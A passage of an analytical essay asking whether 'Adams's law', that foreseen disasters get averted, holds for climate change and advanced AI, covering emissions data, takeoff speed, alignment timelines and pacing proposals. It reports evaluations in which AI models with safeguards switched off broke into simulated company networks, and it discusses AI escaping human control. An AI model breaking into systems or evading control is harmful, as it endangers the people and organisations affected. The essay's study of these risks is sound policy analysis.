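Ten years after Adams's post, emissions are still at about their highest level ever, although they are growing much more slowly. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) estimates that burning fossil fuels and making cement will release 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this year, 0.4% less than in 2025, partly because the conflict with Iran has reduced oil use. Emissions may not fall at all, since Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5% drop to a 0.6% rise. The total including deforestation and other changes in land use is projected to rise from 42.8 billion tonnes in 2025 to a record 43.3 billion. But that total grew by an average of 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before.

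Projections of warming have fallen since the Paris Agreement, but mostly in the early years. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) said in 2025 that projections for the end of the century were between 3 and 3.5°C when governments adopted the treaty. Its latest projection under current policies is 2.8°C (*UN Emissions Gap Report*, reposted by the website Desdemona Despair, 2026). UNEP now says that warming above 1.5°C, the Paris Agreement's more ambitious limit, is unavoidable. Climate Action Tracker projects 2.7°C under current policies, 2.6°C if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035, and 1.9°C if they also keep every longer-term promise they have announced. It says progress has essentially stalled for five years.

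The figures for current policies are closer to warnings than to predictions, since governments may change their policies. Someone who reads 2.7°C as a prediction may be making the mistake Schubert described. But policies can also get worse, so a forecaster can't assume that actual warming will be lower.

Solar and wind power have consistently grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts since the Paris Agreement, according to UNEP. The International Renewable Energy Agency reports that the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024, and from onshore wind by about 70%. The Global Carbon Project finds that solar, wind and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in energy demand.

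Defenders of Adams can fairly point to all of this. People saw a danger, some of them worked on it for decades, and the outlook is less bad than it was. Forecasters underestimated the response, which is decent evidence for sleepwalk bias, at least in this case. Climate Action Tracker even thinks global emissions could be about to peak. And if "doom" means the end of humanity, these projections don't show that Adams was wrong.

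Adams' critics can say that humanity has known about the danger of climate change for generations and is still heading for nearly twice the warming it set out to avoid. If avoiding a disaster means preventing serious harm, climate change is already a counterexample to his law. The law could still be defended by arguing that people will bring the harm under control later, but that depends heavily on the remedy Adams had in mind, which barely exists.

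New removal methods, such as machines that filter carbon dioxide out of the air, remove about 1.07 million tonnes a year, according to State of CDR's *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2026). Fossil fuels and cement emit roughly 36,000 times as much. The total removed rises to 2.04 million tonnes if it includes carbon that people move from one store to another, such as by turning wood into durable charcoal. Older methods, mostly planting and restoring forests, remove about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, but deforestation more than cancels that out.

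Carbon Brief's *The current state of carbon dioxide removal around the world* reports that the new methods are growing by 40% a year. At that rate, two million tonnes would become a billion in a little over eighteen years, so Adams could still be partly right about the technology. But cost is a serious obstacle. For most methods the highest estimates exceed $200 a tonne, and at $200, removing one year's fossil emissions would cost about $7.6 trillion.

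Solar power and carbon removal differ in who has a reason to pay. The owner of a solar panel gets electricity, so once panels became cheap, people bought them whether or not they cared about the climate. Removing carbon dioxide produces little that anyone wants to buy, and the benefit goes to everyone, so Schubert's free-riding condition applies again. The new methods therefore depend on governments and a few voluntary buyers, especially Microsoft, and the Trump administration has frozen or dismantled US government support. Massimo Tavoni, a climate economist in Milan, told the news agency AFP that interest was much lower than two or three years earlier (Terra Daily, *Carbon dioxide removal slow to take off, alarming scientists*, June 2026).

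Waiting for carbon removal technology also increases the amount of carbon dioxide it would have to remove. Carbon Brief reports that delaying ambitious emission cuts by ten years would add at least 150 billion tonnes, about four years of fossil emissions at the present rate.

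## Does the law hold for AI?

Adams told the *How to Fail* reviewer that the Singularity was very probable and would likely turn out all right, because people could see it coming well in advance.

The reviewer replied that, to the extent that Adams was right, humanity would owe a great deal to Eliezer Yudkowsky and his associates. Yudkowsky is an American AI researcher who has warned since the early 2000s that superhuman AI could destroy humanity. The reply is sympathetic to Adams, but it changes the law's meaning, because advance notice then helps only if somebody gives a warning and others act on it. One commenter under the review thought the law was wrong and wanted to say so before people accepted it and became complacent about existential risks. Another complained that it could be used to argue against planning for any disaster.

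The law holds for AI only if people see the danger, the danger approaches slowly enough, and they can agree on a remedy and carry it out in time.

### Do people see the danger?

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that AI would come with no fire alarm, meaning no event that would make it common knowledge that it was time to act. By 2023 people seemed to be reacting without one. In May hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and in November Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. AI had done little damage by then, so optimists could fairly argue that people were responding early. They expected AI to improve gradually and visibly, and regulation to tighten along with it.

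The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had been much gloomier a year earlier. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) called it "wishful thinking" to look at stories of doom and say "we wouldn't let that happen". He expected no strong consensus about the danger until AI systems already posed a meaningful existential risk every year. Even with a consensus, he saw a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way. In 2019 he had given humanity about even odds of rising to such a challenge, but the response to COVID-19 made him less confident.

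Events since then have supported parts of both views. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, so the optimists' best example lasted less than fifteen months. But the American government later took far more drastic action. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*. The next month, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. It describes "a real risk" that AI will improve faster than people can learn to understand or control it.

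A defender of the law can therefore say that people see the danger, which was much harder to claim when Adams gave his interview. But they see it only in general terms and disagree about how large and how near it is. Christiano also noticed that people who think about AI accidents tend to settle on the less outlandish ones, which are much less likely to threaten humanity's existence. A company can share the broad concern about AI and still not know whether the model it is training is the one it will lose control of.

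### Is AI slow enough?

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. Counting from then, humanity has had about sixty years' notice, while governments needed only thirteen to get from the ozone hypothesis to a treaty. But much of that notice was of little use, because nobody could test safeguards on machines that didn't exist. The most useful warning time is probably the period between the first systems that resemble the dangerous ones and the arrival of the dangerous ones. A fast takeoff, meaning a quick rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it, makes that period short.

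Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distinguish the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and firms. Each stage takes time, and electricity and the internet also spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they reject the idea of a fast takeoff. They present slow change as the median outcome and give no probabilities. If they are right, Adams's law has a decent chance of holding for AI, because harm would show up in particular uses while people were still in control.

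Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff reply that the most cautious institutions don't set the pace. Doctors began asking chatbots about their patients without waiting for hospitals to approve a tool. More importantly, AI companies don't need anyone's permission to use AI in their own research. If AI speeds up that research enough, a company could have systems far beyond human ability before most of the economy has adopted much weaker ones.

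This disagreement is partly about where the danger would arise. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to arise mostly in the use of AI across society, where slow adoption gives people time to notice problems. But slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not contain a system that becomes dangerous inside the company that built it.

AI takeoff could be too fast for a legislature to respond to even without a sudden jump. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong to expect a jump, and that AI would get gradually better at improving itself. But he still expected the world to become unrecognizable within years, rather than decades, after AI began to have large effects, and he saw a real chance that it would take only months.

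Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more weight on the speed of the technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still think that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. This is a reasonable position, but it supports Adams' law less than it seems to, because governments are organizations too, and if institutions change slowly, the response to AI will also be slow.

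AI progressed very fast in 2026, at least on some tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them without human help. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder ones in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December these two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in.

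GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the model had its safeguards switched off, faced no security team and got a head start from a setup error. So the result doesn't show that a member of the public could use it to rob a real company. The April and December networks were also different tests, so nobody can calculate a growth rate from them. Still, according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", so even people whose job is to track these abilities can get less warning than they planned for.

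Takeoff speed depends more directly on how well AI does AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating this research, and that it is hard to predict how much that would speed up progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and gave this as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. These are the opinions of people who see the work up close, not measurements.

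Evidence from Kapoor and his colleagues gives reason to doubt that the companies are as close to automating research as they believe. They say AI has improved rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, such as breaking into a network, but they see "a growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out whole research projects, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

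The claim that AI is slow is seriously disputed. A defender of Adams' Law can still argue that AI will change the world slowly, but it is no longer plausible that its abilities are improving slowly.

### When every step looks harmless

Even a slow takeoff might not save people if no single step alarmed them. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes a sudden, decisive catastrophe from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. People might treat each harm as an ordinary problem and never see that together they amount to a disaster.

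Risk can also build up without any visible harm. Suppose each new model has a 0.5% chance (an invented figure) of causing an irreversible failure. A company could reasonably think the benefits of any one release outweighed that risk. Over forty releases, though, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. The chance that all forty go well is about 82%, and each success would make the next release look safer even if the risk hadn't changed.

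Christiano gave a related reason why experience might not teach people enough. Humanity usually solves technical problems by trying things and fixing what fails, as programmers did with the Year 2000 bug. But companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Customers would keep paying, so nothing would force companies to solve alignment until it was too late. Christiano thought researchers could still learn a lot from experiments on weaker systems, but he worried that companies could ignore the results and press ahead.

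### Can people act in time?

Nobody knows how long it would take to solve alignment for AI far more capable than people. In earlier cases, programmers knew how to repair two-digit dates, and chemical companies could develop substitutes for CFCs. Christiano thought in 2022 that the difficulty of alignment was mostly unknown because society had spent so little effort on it. One commenter under Adams's interview doubted the law because of the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take. That tendency is a particular concern with a project nobody has done before.

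AI might shorten the work. Christiano expected that systems able to double the pace of AI research would also greatly speed up alignment research. But AI can't speed up every part of the response equally. Suppose that at today's pace dangerous AI is ten years away, alignment research will take five years, and governments will need two more to turn the results into enforceable rules. If AI makes all research five times faster but politics no faster, dangerous AI will arrive in two years and the rules will take three.

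| | Research at today's pace | Research five times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research finished | 5 years | 1 year |
| Rules in force | 7 years | 3 years |
| Dangerous AI arrives | 10 years | 2 years |

People finish three years early at today's pace and a year late at the faster pace, even though alignment research sped up as much as everything else. Governments could save time by starting on the rules before the research was complete, but they would then have to write rules for safeguards that nobody had invented yet.

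Competition makes agreement harder. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together. Its signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. AI resembles the ozone problem in one respect, since only a few companies build the most advanced models. But a chemical company could stay in business by replacing CFCs with another product, while an AI company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a rival.

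Some of those companies now say they want to slow down. Amodei argued in his September essay that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing its risks can keep up. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already dissented. These statements give Adams' law some support, because competitors rarely ask to be slowed down, and these did so before any catastrophe had happened.

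According to Parekh, neither the US nor the Chinese government joined them at first. Unless governments enforce a slowdown, each company has to trust its rivals to keep to it. A law could remove that problem, but laws take time to pass and more time to take effect. In the faster case in the table, dangerous AI arrives after two years, so waiting eighteen months for a law to take effect would use up three-quarters of the warning time.

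The June intervention shows that governments don't always need years to act. Once officials decided to intervene, they could take a product off the market quickly. But stopping sales doesn't necessarily stop a company from using the same model in its own research, where a fast takeoff would begin.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation that addresses this gap. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through his five principles, which include outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

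If takeoff is fast, the waiting periods would probably do little to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay using a model of takeoff from the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how AI might develop. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, compared with the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

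Someone who rejects a fast takeoff will distrust these estimates, since they come from a model built around one. But that person also needs the delays less, because delays matter most if AI is about to speed up its own development. In that case, these delays look far too short.

The mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's offer amounted to slowing to 85, when the driver needed to stop. The comparison assumes a cliff is nearby, which Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

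Even people who agree about the danger disagree about whether stopping is possible. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because companies can build it safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Amodei's proposals as a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the two countries would probably have to slow down together. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.
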